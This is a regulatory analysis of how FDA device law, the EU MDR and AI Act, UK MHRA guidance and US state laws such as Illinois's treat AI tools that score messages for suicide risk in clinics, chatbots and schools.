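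A tool for non-urgent decisions can still count as a device if its developer explains too little about how it works. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases, but it is a device because the professional can't tell which facts it used, whether the test data were separate from the training data, or which variables mattered most. In another, software that ranks depression treatments is a device because it doesn't provide the full studies behind the ranking or identify those that best match the patient. A developer that builds a risk tool on another company's language model may struggle to give these details, because it often doesn't know what data the model was trained on. The 2026 guidance accepts a more general summary of the method than the 2022 version seemed to require.

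Software that meets all four criteria for the exemption is still a device if it belongs in the FDA's highest risk class. If the government finds that a type of software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, it can also remove the exemption by issuing an order after public comment. It could do this for suicide-risk scores if evidence of harm emerged, without a new statute.

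### Software that advises the public

The exemption doesn't cover the chatbot company, because its users are not health professionals. The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. On a strict reading, that definition could include a program that detects signs of suicidal thinking and advises the user to call a helpline.

In practice, the FDA concentrates its oversight on products that could endanger a patient if they failed. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a presentation by an FDA psychiatrist, gives a mental health example for each of three levels of oversight. An app that sends motivational tips to reduce stress is not a device. An app that offers people diagnosed with anxiety a "Skill of the Day" to help them cope is a device, but the FDA does not enforce its device rules against it. An app that provides computerised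 behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder, alongside a clinician's care, is a device that the FDA regulates.

Most chatbot companies keep their products in the first group by describing them as general assistants or wellness products. The law partly supports them, because Congress also excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA goes further in *General Wellness* (2026), saying it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products even to find out whether they are devices.

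The wording of a company's claims can determine whether the FDA treats its software as a medical device. Under the FDA's general wellness policy, a company may say that its software reduces stress, improves sleep or builds self-esteem. It may also mention certain illnesses if it refers only to the accepted benefits of a healthy lifestyle. The FDA gives the example of an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety". If the company claims that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder, the policy no longer covers it.

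A risk tool is a poor fit for the FDA's wellness policy, which excludes products intended to screen for or monitor a disease and products whose alerts recommend specific clinical action. These limits apply to a product's functions and user interface as well as its advertising. A chatbot that secretly scored users for depression would therefore not qualify simply because its website mentioned only "wellbeing".

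The helpline banner is harder to classify. The FDA allows a wellness product to suggest that a user see a health professional, as long as the notice doesn't name a disease or call the result abnormal. The FDA had physical measurements such as heart rate in mind, but a banner that says "Support is available" and gives a phone number also meets these conditions, unlike one announcing that the software has found signs of suicidal depression. Gonzalez and Newberger criticise the rule because they think people will be confused if a product advises them to seek help without giving the reason.

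The banner must also be low-risk. The FDA's examples of higher-risk products are physical, such as implants, lasers and sunlamps, and none involves harmful advice or a missed warning. But the agency also tells companies to consider whether it already regulates products of the same type. It regulates computerised behavioural therapy, which counts against treating a therapy chatbot as low-risk but is little help in judging a banner on a general chatbot.

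An alert looks more medical when it goes to someone other than the user. If a chatbot company's software assesses a user and tells a parent or friend to check on them, it is giving a recommendation to something like a caregiver. Having trained staff review each case, as OpenAI does, makes the alert less automatic but doesn't change its purpose. The FDA's two January guidance documents don't address such alerts.

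Strict enforcement could discourage companies from scanning for suicidal messages, because the scanning function might be a device and a company that ignores the messages has no such function. If the FDA required a full review of every helpline banner, some companies might remove the banner. So it makes sense for the FDA to leave simple safety features alone, but that reasoning doesn't extend to products sold to detect or treat mental illness.

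The present approach is weak because it depends heavily on what companies choose to claim. The FDA acknowledges that consumers may not know the difference between a wellness app and a medical device. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Science & Tech Spotlight* that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Many used products that no regulator had assessed for that purpose. The FDA also states that falling under its wellness policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

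The FDA can be stricter when it thinks a product's function is medical. It once sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, arguing that estimating blood pressure was "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company claimed. That reasoning would apply easily to a suicide-risk score. But as Gonzalez and Newberger explain, the 2026 wellness guidance largely abandons this reasoning for non-invasive sensors, if companies avoid medical claims and don't present unvalidated values as clinical ones.

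### Does a school's scanner have a medical purpose?

A school's aim of keeping its pupils safe isn't necessarily a medical purpose. A teacher who reads a worrying essay and tells the head hasn't made a diagnosis. A scanner that searches messages for threats, bullying, drugs and self-harm, then passes the ones it finds to an adult, can be seen as doing the same job on a larger scale.

The argument that a risk tool is not a medical device weakens as the product becomes more specific. A vendor that offers to "flag concerning content" is describing a safety service, but one that offers to identify pupils with depression or estimate each child's chance of attempting suicide is describing a health assessment. The FDA would look first at the vendor's claims and the product's design, since the vendor is responsible for the labelling. If a school used a general content filter to list depressed pupils,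 that would not automatically change the vendor's intended use.

If the scanner has a medical purpose, the school is in a worse position than the clinic. The decision-support exemption covers advice to a school nurse or psychologist, but not to a head teacher or an IT administrator. The wellness policy doesn't cover a tool that screens children for suicide risk. The FDA would then treat the scanner as a device unless it decided not to enforce the rules.

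This question has received little official attention. The FDA's 2025 list of device types for its advisers includes no school monitoring product. A developer selling one model to all three deployers could therefore need FDA authorisation for the clinic's version while selling the school's version as safety software. The model would make the same mistakes in both places, and the school would probably have fewer people able to recognise them.

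### Routes to market

If the FDA regulates a risk tool as a device, the tool's route to market depends on how risky it is and on whether a similar product already exists. The FDA puts devices into three classes. All devices must meet basic requirements, such as registration and reporting of serious problems, unless a regulation exempts them. Most devices in the lowest class need no review before sale. Devices in the middle class may also have to meet "special controls" for their type, which can include clinical testing and particular warnings. Devices in the highest class face the strictest review.

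| Route | When a developer uses it | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance, or 510(k) | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is as safe and effective as the existing one |
| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no similar device | General and special controls can make the new type reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence |

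People often call all three "FDA approval", but strictly the word applies only to the last.

The clinic's tool would probably need the De Novo route, because the FDA has listed no authorised device that predicts suicide or self-harm from messages. Once the agency accepted one, later developers could seek clearance by showing that theirs was equivalent. That would spare them much of the first developer's work, which may be one reason to wait.

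The FDA could also decide that the risk is too high for De Novo. A missed warning might contribute to a death, and an FDA official named delayed crisis detection as a risk of diagnostic software, according to the agency's minutes of the November 2025 meeting. The case for premarket approval would be stronger if nobody at the clinic read messages with low scores. A missed alert would delay help for the patient if staff still read every message, but it could do much more harm if they didn't.

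Authorisation for the clinic wouldn't cover the chatbot company. Most digital mental health devices are available only on prescription, and the FDA says that switching a cleared device from prescription to direct sale to the public would probably require a new submission. Instructions adequate for a nurse may not be enough for a frightened person using the device alone. A developer that wants to make frequent model updates can ask for approval of a change plan, so that each planned update doesn't need a new review.

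### What the FDA has authorised

By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices. Most provide treatment, such as computerised behavioural therapy or programs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and sleep problems. The diagnostic products include tests that measure attention and software that helps clinicians diagnose autism in children. The conditions on the FDA's list include insomnia, opioid addiction and postnatal depression, but not suicide risk.

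The agency also said at the time that none of its more than 1,200 authorised AI-enabled devices was for mental health. However, Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, a page from the app company Veisund, found six autism diagnosis aids on the FDA's list of AI devices. The FDA counted autism as a mental illness in its 2025 briefing, so its statement seems to conflict with its own definition. This does not affect the position of chatbots, because the autism aids give a clinician a statistical estimate and do not hold therapeutic conversations.

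The FDA has authorised more psychiatric products since, but none is a mental health chatbot. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista* (Kuntz, 2026) reports the clearance of a prescription smartphone app for adults with schizophrenia, which treats "negative symptoms", such as loss of motivation and reduced emotional expression, alongside a clinician's care. *Flow Neuroscience Launches FDA-Approved At-Home tDCS Treatment for Major Depressive Disorder* (Pennic, 2026) describes a prescription device that patients use at home to pass a weak electric current through the scalp. Neither product reads a patient's messages to estimate risk.

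In December 2025 the FDA cleared a diabetes app from UpDoc that uses a language model to talk with patients, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. A fixed algorithm, rather than the model, adjusts the insulin dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor, which let the FDA clear the app in the same category as existing dose calculators. A suicide-risk tool has no equivalent fixed calculation, because the difficult part is interpreting what the person means.

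In September 2026, Moen (*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, 2026) counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's AI device list and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. The GAO confirmed on 20 November that the FDA had still not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies advertise that the FDA has given their chatbots a designation for faster review, but this doesn't guarantee authorisation.

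Some generative AI products are available to patients as medical devices. MedTech Dive reports that Limbic and SonderMind have joined an FDA pilot that exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect evidence. According to *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, Limbic's voice therapy service includes a model that detects suicidal thoughts, but the service isn't meant for patients who already have them.

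## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom classify risk tools?

In the European Union, the clinic's risk tool is almost certainly a medical device, and an independent body will probably have to review it before the developer can sell it. The chatbot company and the school mostly fall outside device law, as in the United States, as long as the developer makes no medical claims. The AI Act, a newer law, is due to add duties for the clinic's tool in 2028. The UK also treats the clinic's tool as a device but classifies software under older, looser rules.

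### What the maker says it is for

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021. It defines a device as a product that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as the diagnosis, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease. The US definition doesn't mention prediction, so a US developer can argue that a tool isn't a device because it only predicts, but a European developer can't. The European definition also covers the investigation of a "pathological process or state", which weakens the objection that suicide is an act and not a disease.

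The manufacturer, normally the developer, sets a product's intended purpose through the label, instructions, sales material and its own clinical evaluation. The product's capabilities matter much less. In *Brain Products* (C-219/11, 2012), the EU Court of Justice held that equipment for recording brain activity is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends a medical use. A competitor had argued that such equipment was a device even if the company selling it said it was not for medical use. A model can therefore be a device when the developer sells it to the clinic but not when it sells the same model to the school.

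As in the US, a disclaimer in small print doesn't cancel a medical claim in the company's advertising.

EU law differs most from US law on software for professionals. Congress exempted some clinical decision support if a professional can review the basis for the advice, but the EU has no such exemption. In *Snitem* (C-329/16, 2017), the Court of Justice held that a program was a device if it used a patient's data to warn a doctor about unsuitable drugs or excessive doses. A tool that estimates a patient's one-year suicide risk for a care review would probably not face enforcement in the US, but it is a device in the EU.

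A hospital that builds its own tool may use it on its own patients without the usual certification if no equivalent product on the market meets their needs, the hospital documents the design, and it doesn't pass the tool to another organisation. A developer that sells its tool to customers can't use this exception.

The MDR's preamble excludes software for general purposes and for lifestyle and wellbeing. This helps the chatbot company, which shows a banner with a helpline number but does not claim to diagnose anyone. The exclusion would not cover a company that promoted its chatbot as a treatment for depression.

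### How Rule 11 ranks software

The MDR has four risk classes, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. A manufacturer can usually certify a class I program itself. In the higher classes, an independent "notified body" must assess the product before it can carry the CE mark and go on sale, as Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules* explains.

Rule 11 sets the class for most software. It starts from the decision that someone makes with the software's information. If the information serves decisions about diagnosis or treatment, the software is in class IIa, with two exceptions:

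- If the decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, or an operation, the software is in class IIb.
- If the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration, it is in class III.

Software that monitors the body has its own ranking, and everything else is in class I.

On that wording alone, the clinic's tool could belong in class III, because a nurse who trusts a falsely low score may not phone a patient who then dies. But almost any medical decision can lead to death if enough goes wrong, so a literal reading would leave very little in class IIa.

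The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, offers a narrower reading in its guidance on software. It also considers how much influence the software has on the decision, using a grid adapted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum:

| State of the patient | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
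| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

A situation is critical if timely treatment is vital to avoid death or lasting harm, as in a suicidal crisis. The forum counts triage as driving care, while information that triggers no action in the near term merely "informs" it. The clinic's tool is in class IIb because it sorts patients and a nurse responds to an alert within minutes.

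### Why the class is disputable

A developer could argue for class IIa because staff read every message anyway, so an alert changes only the reading order. A critic could argue for class III if nobody reads the messages with low scores, because the software's score alone then determines that those patients can wait. Either argument may be right, depending on whether a clinic's staff read every message.

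A tool's class depends on the developer's stated purpose, not on how each clinic uses it. A developer that wants class IIa can state in the instructions that staff must read all messages. If a clinic then stops reading them, it is using the tool outside its intended purpose, and the certified class no longer reflects the risk.

One existing certification gives some support for placing these tools in a lower class. Ada Assess, a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses, including mental disorders, holds a CE certificate in class IIa, according to Kleine, Kokje and colleagues in *AI-enabled clinical decision support tools for mental healthcare*. But Ada's users come to it with symptoms and answer its questions, while a tool that reads personal messages has to find an emergency among thousands of routine ones. If the developer and the notified body can't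 agree on a class, a national regulator decides.

A further rule, Rule 22, applies to products that treat people as well as assess them. It puts them in class III, the highest class, if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment. One example in the regulators' guidance is cognitive therapy software that adjusts its treatment of depression according to its own diagnostic feedback. A chatbot like Talkspace's Tee could therefore be in class III if its maker offered it in Europe as a treatment for depression. Under the same guidance, the software would be in class IIa if a specialist used its results to choose the therapy.

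### Review before sale and surveillance after it

A notified body is an organisation, often a private testing company, that an EU country has appointed to assess products. It audits the developer's quality management. It also examines the technical documentation for every class III device, but can examine only a sample in classes IIa and IIb. Its certificates last up to five years.

The file must contain a clinical evaluation. Under the regulators' guidance for software, the developer uses this evaluation to show that the output has an accepted link to the condition, that the program reliably produces the right output from its input, and that the output is accurate and useful for the intended patients.

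The third part is hard for a risk tool, because few studies have followed people to see who came to harm. A developer can make the task easier by claiming less. If it claims only that the tool finds messages mentioning suicide, it needs clinicians to label a representative set of messages. If it claims that the tool predicts suicide attempts, it needs to know what happened to the people who wrote the messages. Clinics should check which claim the certificate covers, since certification for detecting suicidal language does not cover predicting suicide.

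After sale, the developer must keep collecting data on how the tool performs. It must write a safety report at least every two years for class IIa tools and every year for higher classes. It normally has 15 days to report a serious incident to the national regulator, or 10 days if someone has died. The developer must also tell the notified body about substantial changes to the product, and the notified body audits the developer at least once a year.

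These duties work poorly for missed cases. If a tool fails to flag someone who later dies, the clinic may never connect the death to the software, and the developer may never hear of it. It is also unclear when a missed case counts as a reportable incident if the developer disclosed that the tool misses one person in five. The clinic can help by checking a sample of low-scoring messages and sending the results to the developer.

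### The AI Act's first route to high risk

The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

The first route applies to products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third party to assess it. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* points out that most AI devices need assessment by a notified body and therefore qualify. The clinic's tool would qualify by this route in class IIa, IIb or III, but not in class I, so the dispute over Rule 11 also decides whether the AI Act's main duties apply.

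The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the product's life, check its training data for bias and gaps, keep technical records, log the system's operation, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The clinic must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, and keep its logs for at least six months. Much of this repeats device law, and the notified body checks both sets of rules in one procedure. The requirements on training data and bias are more explicit than those in the MDR, which matters for a tool that may work worse for some dialects or age groups.

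### What Annex III lists

The second route is Annex III, a list of uses that are high-risk whether or not the product is a device. Its eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The list doesn't mention diagnosis or mental health, although some vendors state that it includes psychiatric diagnosis.

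The entry closest to risk tools, listed under essential services, covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical aid, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". It would clearly include AI that ranks incoming patients in a hospital emergency department. It probably also includes an algorithm that a crisis line uses to choose which texter to answer first, though a text to a charity is not obviously an emergency call.

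The clinic is a borderline case because its tool sorts patients by urgency, but most people would not call an outpatient clinic's inbox emergency healthcare. If the tool is a device in class IIa or above, this hardly matters, because the first route already makes it high-risk. Another entry covers AI that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for services, including healthcare. If a public health service used a score to decide who got a place in treatment, the score would fall under that entry.

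The chatbot company's banner does not match any entry on the list. Software that called an ambulance would come closer, but the relevant entry covers setting priorities in the emergency services' response, and the dispatcher would still set those.

For schools, Annex III lists admissions, grading learning outcomes, assessing the level of education a person should receive, and monitoring tests for cheating. A scanner that looks for signs of suicidal thinking does none of these.

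Systems on the list can avoid high-risk status if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task. A risk tool would not qualify, because the exception excludes any system that profiles people, and estimating someone's psychiatric risk is profiling.

### Why the ban on emotion recognition misses typed text

Article 5 of the AI Act bans a few practices outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. One is using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban seems at first to cover the school's scanner.

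The wording of the ban doesn't limit it to any kind of data. But the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. The preamble also refers to biometric data when it explains the ban. The European Commission concluded in its February 2025 guidelines that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data. Under the guidelines, a system may not infer emotions from how someone types, because typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic, but the ban doesn't apply to inferring them from the content of a written text.

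The guidelines also interpret the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly, stating that it would not cover a system meant to detect depression in a school or workplace. The AI Act therefore prohibits a school from inferring a pupil's sadness from a recorded voice, but not from the pupil's private messages.

There are arguments for banning emotion recognition from faces and voices but not from text. Pupils choose the words in a message, whereas a face or voice reveals feelings they haven't chosen to express. A ban that covered text might also stop a school from acting on an explicit threat of suicide. But the preamble's main objection to emotion recognition, that it is unreliable and that emotional expression varies across cultures and individuals, applies to written language too. And pupils who write to a friend haven't chosen to tell the school how they feel.

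The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could still read the ban literally and apply it to text. Until one does, the school's scanner appears to be neither banned nor high-risk, as long as it analyzes only text and the developer makes no medical claim. This version of the model, which scans children, then has the lightest duties under the EU's product rules. The main EU constraint on the school is the GDPR, alongside national law on schools.

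A different ban could affect the chatbot company. It covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. Showing a helpline number doesn't do that, but a company that used high scores to keep distressed users online, or to sell them something, would run a serious risk of breaching the ban.

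### Which duties apply now

The EU has postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which, unlike the separate proposed changes to the GDPR, is already law. The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. That was less than a week before the original 2 August deadline for the uses in Annex III.

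| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans, including emotion recognition in schools | C may not analyse pupils' voices or faces for emotions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules | B must make clear that users are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | None for risk scoring |
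| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III uses | Crisis lines and emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | A's tool, as a medical device |

One reason for the delay is that the European technical standards written for the Act are late. Following them is the easiest way for developers to show compliance. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

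A system that is on the market before the new duties take effect for its category is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly, so developers have some incentive to sell early. This matters less for large language models, which companies replace often.

Device law still applies, so the clinic's tool needs its CE mark now, whatever happens to the AI Act. The main exception is for some older products. Before 2021, the law put much medical software in class I, and a developer that certified its program then may keep selling it until the end of 2028 if it has applied to a notified body and hasn't significantly changed the program's design or purpose. A clinic buying a risk tool should therefore ask which law the CE mark refers to.

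### The plan to loosen device law

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the MDR, after companies had complained about cost and uncertainty and some had withdrawn products that hospitals needed. The proposal would rewrite Rule 11 to follow the international forum's grid more closely. A Commission official told RAPS (2026), a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the aim was to keep software that has little effect on patients out of the high classes. The official conceded that it was hard to "take a matrix and try to turn it into words".

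Lawyers and industry disagree about the effect of the proposed wording. RAPS's *Don't change course based on proposed MDR, IVDR reforms* (2026) describes a rule under which software starts in class I and moves up only if it meets an exception. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, the same proposal confirms that almost all medical software belongs in class IIa or above. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, from COCIR, a trade association for medical technology companies, criticizes the terms "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" as too open to interpretation.

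The clinic's tool would probably stay above class I on any of these readings, because a suicidal crisis is a critical situation. The change to Rule 11 matters more for tools that track mood or estimate risk over a year. If such a tool dropped to class I, it would no longer need a notified body's review, so it would also lose high-risk status under the first route of the AI Act. These tools would still shape the care of psychiatric patients, so the cost savings do not seem to justify losing both forms of oversight, at least until developers publish better evidence of accuracy.

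The same proposal would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. Industry wanted this in the Digital Omnibus on AI but didn't get it. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) notes that devices remain under both sets of rules after the deal. The question is still open in the device reform. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several governments support a single framework for AI devices, while some want more detailed powers to set AI requirements within device law. The duties due in August 2028 may therefore never apply to the clinic's tool in their present form.

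The reform is not yet law. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In its June report, the Council expected the full Parliament to vote in early 2027, but the Spanish health news outlet Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) puts the vote in December 2026. On 8 December, health ministers agreed on the governments' position, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). After Parliament votes, it and the governments must agree on one text, and the current Rule 11 applies until they do.

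### The UK's older rules

Great Britain still regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow the EU directives that the MDR replaced and have no equivalent of Rule 11. Much stand-alone software falls in class I, where developers certify their own products, unless the software allows direct diagnosis. Northern Ireland applies the EU's rules, and Great Britain still accepts the CE mark as well as its own UKCA mark. The government plans to replace the 2002 rules and move some software into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices on sale and report serious incidents.

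Unlike the FDA, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has published guidance specifically on mental health software. The guidance, *Digital mental health technology* (2026), covers apps, chatbots and other digital products. The MHRA last revised it in July.

Under the guidance, developers start with a product's intended purpose, then work out whether it is a medical device and, if so, in which class. Device status depends on whether the product has a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a mental health condition or its symptoms, and whether it does enough with a person's data. A digital leaflet about depression, for example, does not. The guidance also covers the functions such products commonly perform, products that combine several modules, and the EU's classification rules for developers who sell there.

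Great Britain treats the running example much as the EU does. The clinic's tool is a medical device because it has a medical purpose and processes each message. A chatbot for everyday wellbeing and a school scanner sold as a safety product are not medical devices. The main differences are that the clinic's tool may fall into a lower class in Great Britain, and that the AI Act's ban and high-risk duties do not apply to products sold only there. Great Britain has no general AI statute of its own.

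The MHRA began the second phase of its project on these products in May 2026. According to the project page, this phase will run until autumn 2028 and aims to develop proportionate ways to regulate and evaluate the products. The results will feed into the new device rules and a national commission on AI in healthcare.

### A triage chatbot with a certificate

The closest thing to a certified risk tool in the UK is Limbic Access, a chatbot that National Health Service (NHS) talking-therapy services use for new referrals. It has been registered as a class IIa device since January 2023, so an independent body has reviewed it. Its maker, Limbic, is also taking part in the FDA's pilot.

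As Kleine and colleagues describe it, a person who wants treatment gives some personal details and describes their symptoms, and the chatbot asks more detailed questions in response. It then estimates the most likely diagnoses and sends a report to the clinician. It redirects people who aren't eligible for the service, tags high-risk patients, and recommends that staff assess them sooner.

People using Limbic Access know that they are applying for treatment and that the questions are about their mental health. The clinic's tool instead reads whatever patients happen to write, often about appointments or prescriptions, and has to find the few messages that signal danger. Limbic Access's certificate is therefore weak evidence that software can find those messages. It does show that an independent reviewer will accept a conversational product that sorts psychiatric patients by urgency, and that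 such a product can be class IIa, at least under the UK's rules.

### Seven products out of 84

Certified products of any kind are rare in this field. Kleine and colleagues looked for AI products authorised in the US, the EU or the UK that help professionals diagnose mental disorders, predict their course or choose treatment. They started in July 2023 with patents, conference exhibitor lists and databases of AI devices, and checked again in April 2024. They could find websites for 84 of 240 product names, and seven products met their criteria.

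Two of the seven help diagnose autism in children, and three recommend antidepressants. The other two, Ada Assess and Limbic Access, are the only ones that work from conversation. None predicts suicide from ordinary messages.

Some of the other 77 would not have needed authorisation as decision support, so they were not necessarily all on sale illegally. The review excluded wellness apps, programs without AI, drug companies, and products that treat patients without advising a clinician. The figure is also more than two years old, and the market has grown since.

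The review found independent tests, on data that the developer had not used for training, for only two of the seven products. None of the five studies was a randomised trial or reported on harms, and on average they included 52% of the items in a standard checklist for reporting trials of AI.

One of those studies tested Ada's app on 49 outpatients at a psychotherapy clinic. For mood disorders such as depression, the app identified 65% to 71% of the patients whom therapists had diagnosed and correctly ruled out 50% to 67% of the others. At best, a positive result roughly doubled the odds that a patient had the disorder. In another study, six people entered 20 written case descriptions, and the app's diagnoses matched the textbook ones less often for children and adolescents than for adults. Both studies used the self-help version of the app, which may differ from the certified version, so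 they provide little evidence about the latter.

A buyer would also have struggled to check these products. Kleine and colleagues asked 29 vendors for missing details such as the risk class. Six replied, and three supplied the details. Three products with CE certificates did not appear in EUDAMED, the EU's device database, and the researchers could not find their risk class anywhere. Registration was voluntary at the time. The EU made it compulsory for new devices in May 2026, so a clinic can now expect to find a tool's class and certificate in the database before buying.

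## Which laws forbid AI to judge mental states, and which require it?

Illinois bars psychologists and most other therapists from letting AI detect a client's mental state. Twelve other states have passed laws requiring the makers of companion chatbots to detect users who express suicidal thoughts. Companion chatbots are designed for ongoing, human-like relationships with their users.

These laws seldom conflict directly because they apply to different parties. But a company may be required to run software on a stranger's messages that a therapist in Illinois is forbidden to run on a patient's.

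### What Illinois bans

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025. Nobody may offer therapy to the public in Illinois, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for support work such as scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but may not allow it to:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
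- interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication
- generate recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved
- "detect emotions or mental states"

The ban on AI treatment plans has an exception for plans that the professional reviews. The ban on detecting mental states has no such exception, so a psychologist could break the law by using software to flag messages for psychiatric risk, even if they read every flagged message themselves.

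The Act doesn't define "detect" or "mental states". Most risk tools work by finding messages that express suicidal thoughts, and wanting to die is a mental state in the ordinary sense. A developer would therefore have a weak argument that its tool only predicts an act, a suicide attempt.

The definition of AI gives the developer a better argument. Illinois borrows it from the state's Human Rights Act, which covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. Matching messages against a fixed list of crisis words arguably involves no inference, so a therapist could perhaps still use that method, though it is crude. Crisis Text Line started with it.

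The Act also lets AI analyse anonymised data "to track client progress or identify trends" if a licensed professional reviews the results. A clinic could use such an analysis to find that crisis messages peak on Sunday evenings and add staff then, but not to identify which patient to phone. If a developer replaced names with numbers that the clinic could match back to patients, the data would hardly be anonymous.

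Patients can't waive the ban. The Act requires their written consent before AI assists with a recorded or transcribed session, and accepting broad terms of use doesn't count as consent. Even with consent, AI may do only support work.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates complaints and, after a hearing, can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one patient or one message, which would greatly affect the potential fines for a clinic that scans 100,000 messages a month.

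### One clinic, two owners

Suppose the clinic in the running example is in Chicago and a psychologist runs it. The Act's list of licensed professionals includes clinical psychologists, social workers, counsellors, family therapists, music therapists and advanced practice psychiatric nurses. The psychologist is therefore not allowed to let the model score patients' messages. Arguing that the clinic, as a company, operates the software would not help much, because the ban covers what a professional "allows", and whoever runs the clinic decides what to buy. It is less clear whether the ban covers an employed psychologist who only receives the alerts.

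If a psychiatrist takes over the clinic, the ban no longer applies. The list ends with any other professional whom the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician", and a psychiatrist is a physician. The same model can then score the same patients' messages, with the same errors. Privacy and device law still apply.

Illinois licenses physicians under a separate medical law, which may explain the exclusion. But taken literally, the exclusion would bar psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, because only a "licensed professional" may conduct therapy. A court would probably reject that reading, since a medical licence already covers the treatment of mental illness.

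If a clinic employs both psychiatrists and psychologists, and a psychiatrist passes on an alert about a psychologist's patient, the psychologist may have "allowed" the detection. The cautious course is to scan only the messages of patients the psychiatrist treats.

The Act has little effect on the chatbot company's helpline banner if the company doesn't offer therapy. A head teacher, who is not a licensed professional, may receive the school's alerts, but a licensed social worker who sets up the same system risks a fine. Crisis-line volunteers are in a similar position to the head teacher. The ban therefore applies most clearly to people trained to recognise a false alarm.

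### How other states differ

Counts of the states with laws on mental health chatbots differ. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists at least eight laws devoted to mental health chatbots. It adds Utah and Delaware, and groups Colorado's law with those on companion chatbots.

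According to DHInsights' *State legislatures become testing ground for mental health AI oversight* (2026), an earlier and even broader review of bills from 2022 to mid-2025 found 143 that could affect mental health AI, 20 of which had become law in 11 states. Most of those bills dealt with mental health only in passing.

The counts differ because the laws do different things. Utah, for example, bans no therapy chatbot.

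| State | What the law bans | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Therapy without a licensed professional; therapists' use of AI to detect mental states | Written consent for AI work on recorded sessions | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation; up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | Offering AI as a provider of professional mental health care; therapists' use of AI in direct care | Therapists' review of AI-produced paperwork | State health officials; up to $15,000 per violation |
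| Utah | Selling users' messages; using them to target advertising | Notice that the chatbot is AI | Division of Consumer Protection; up to $2,500 per violation |
| Tennessee | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | No further duty | Enforcement under the state's consumer-protection law |
| Colorado | Chatbots' claims to be licensed professionals, including lawyers and dietitians | From 2027, notice that the chatbot is AI, and a procedure for suicidal users | Attorney general |

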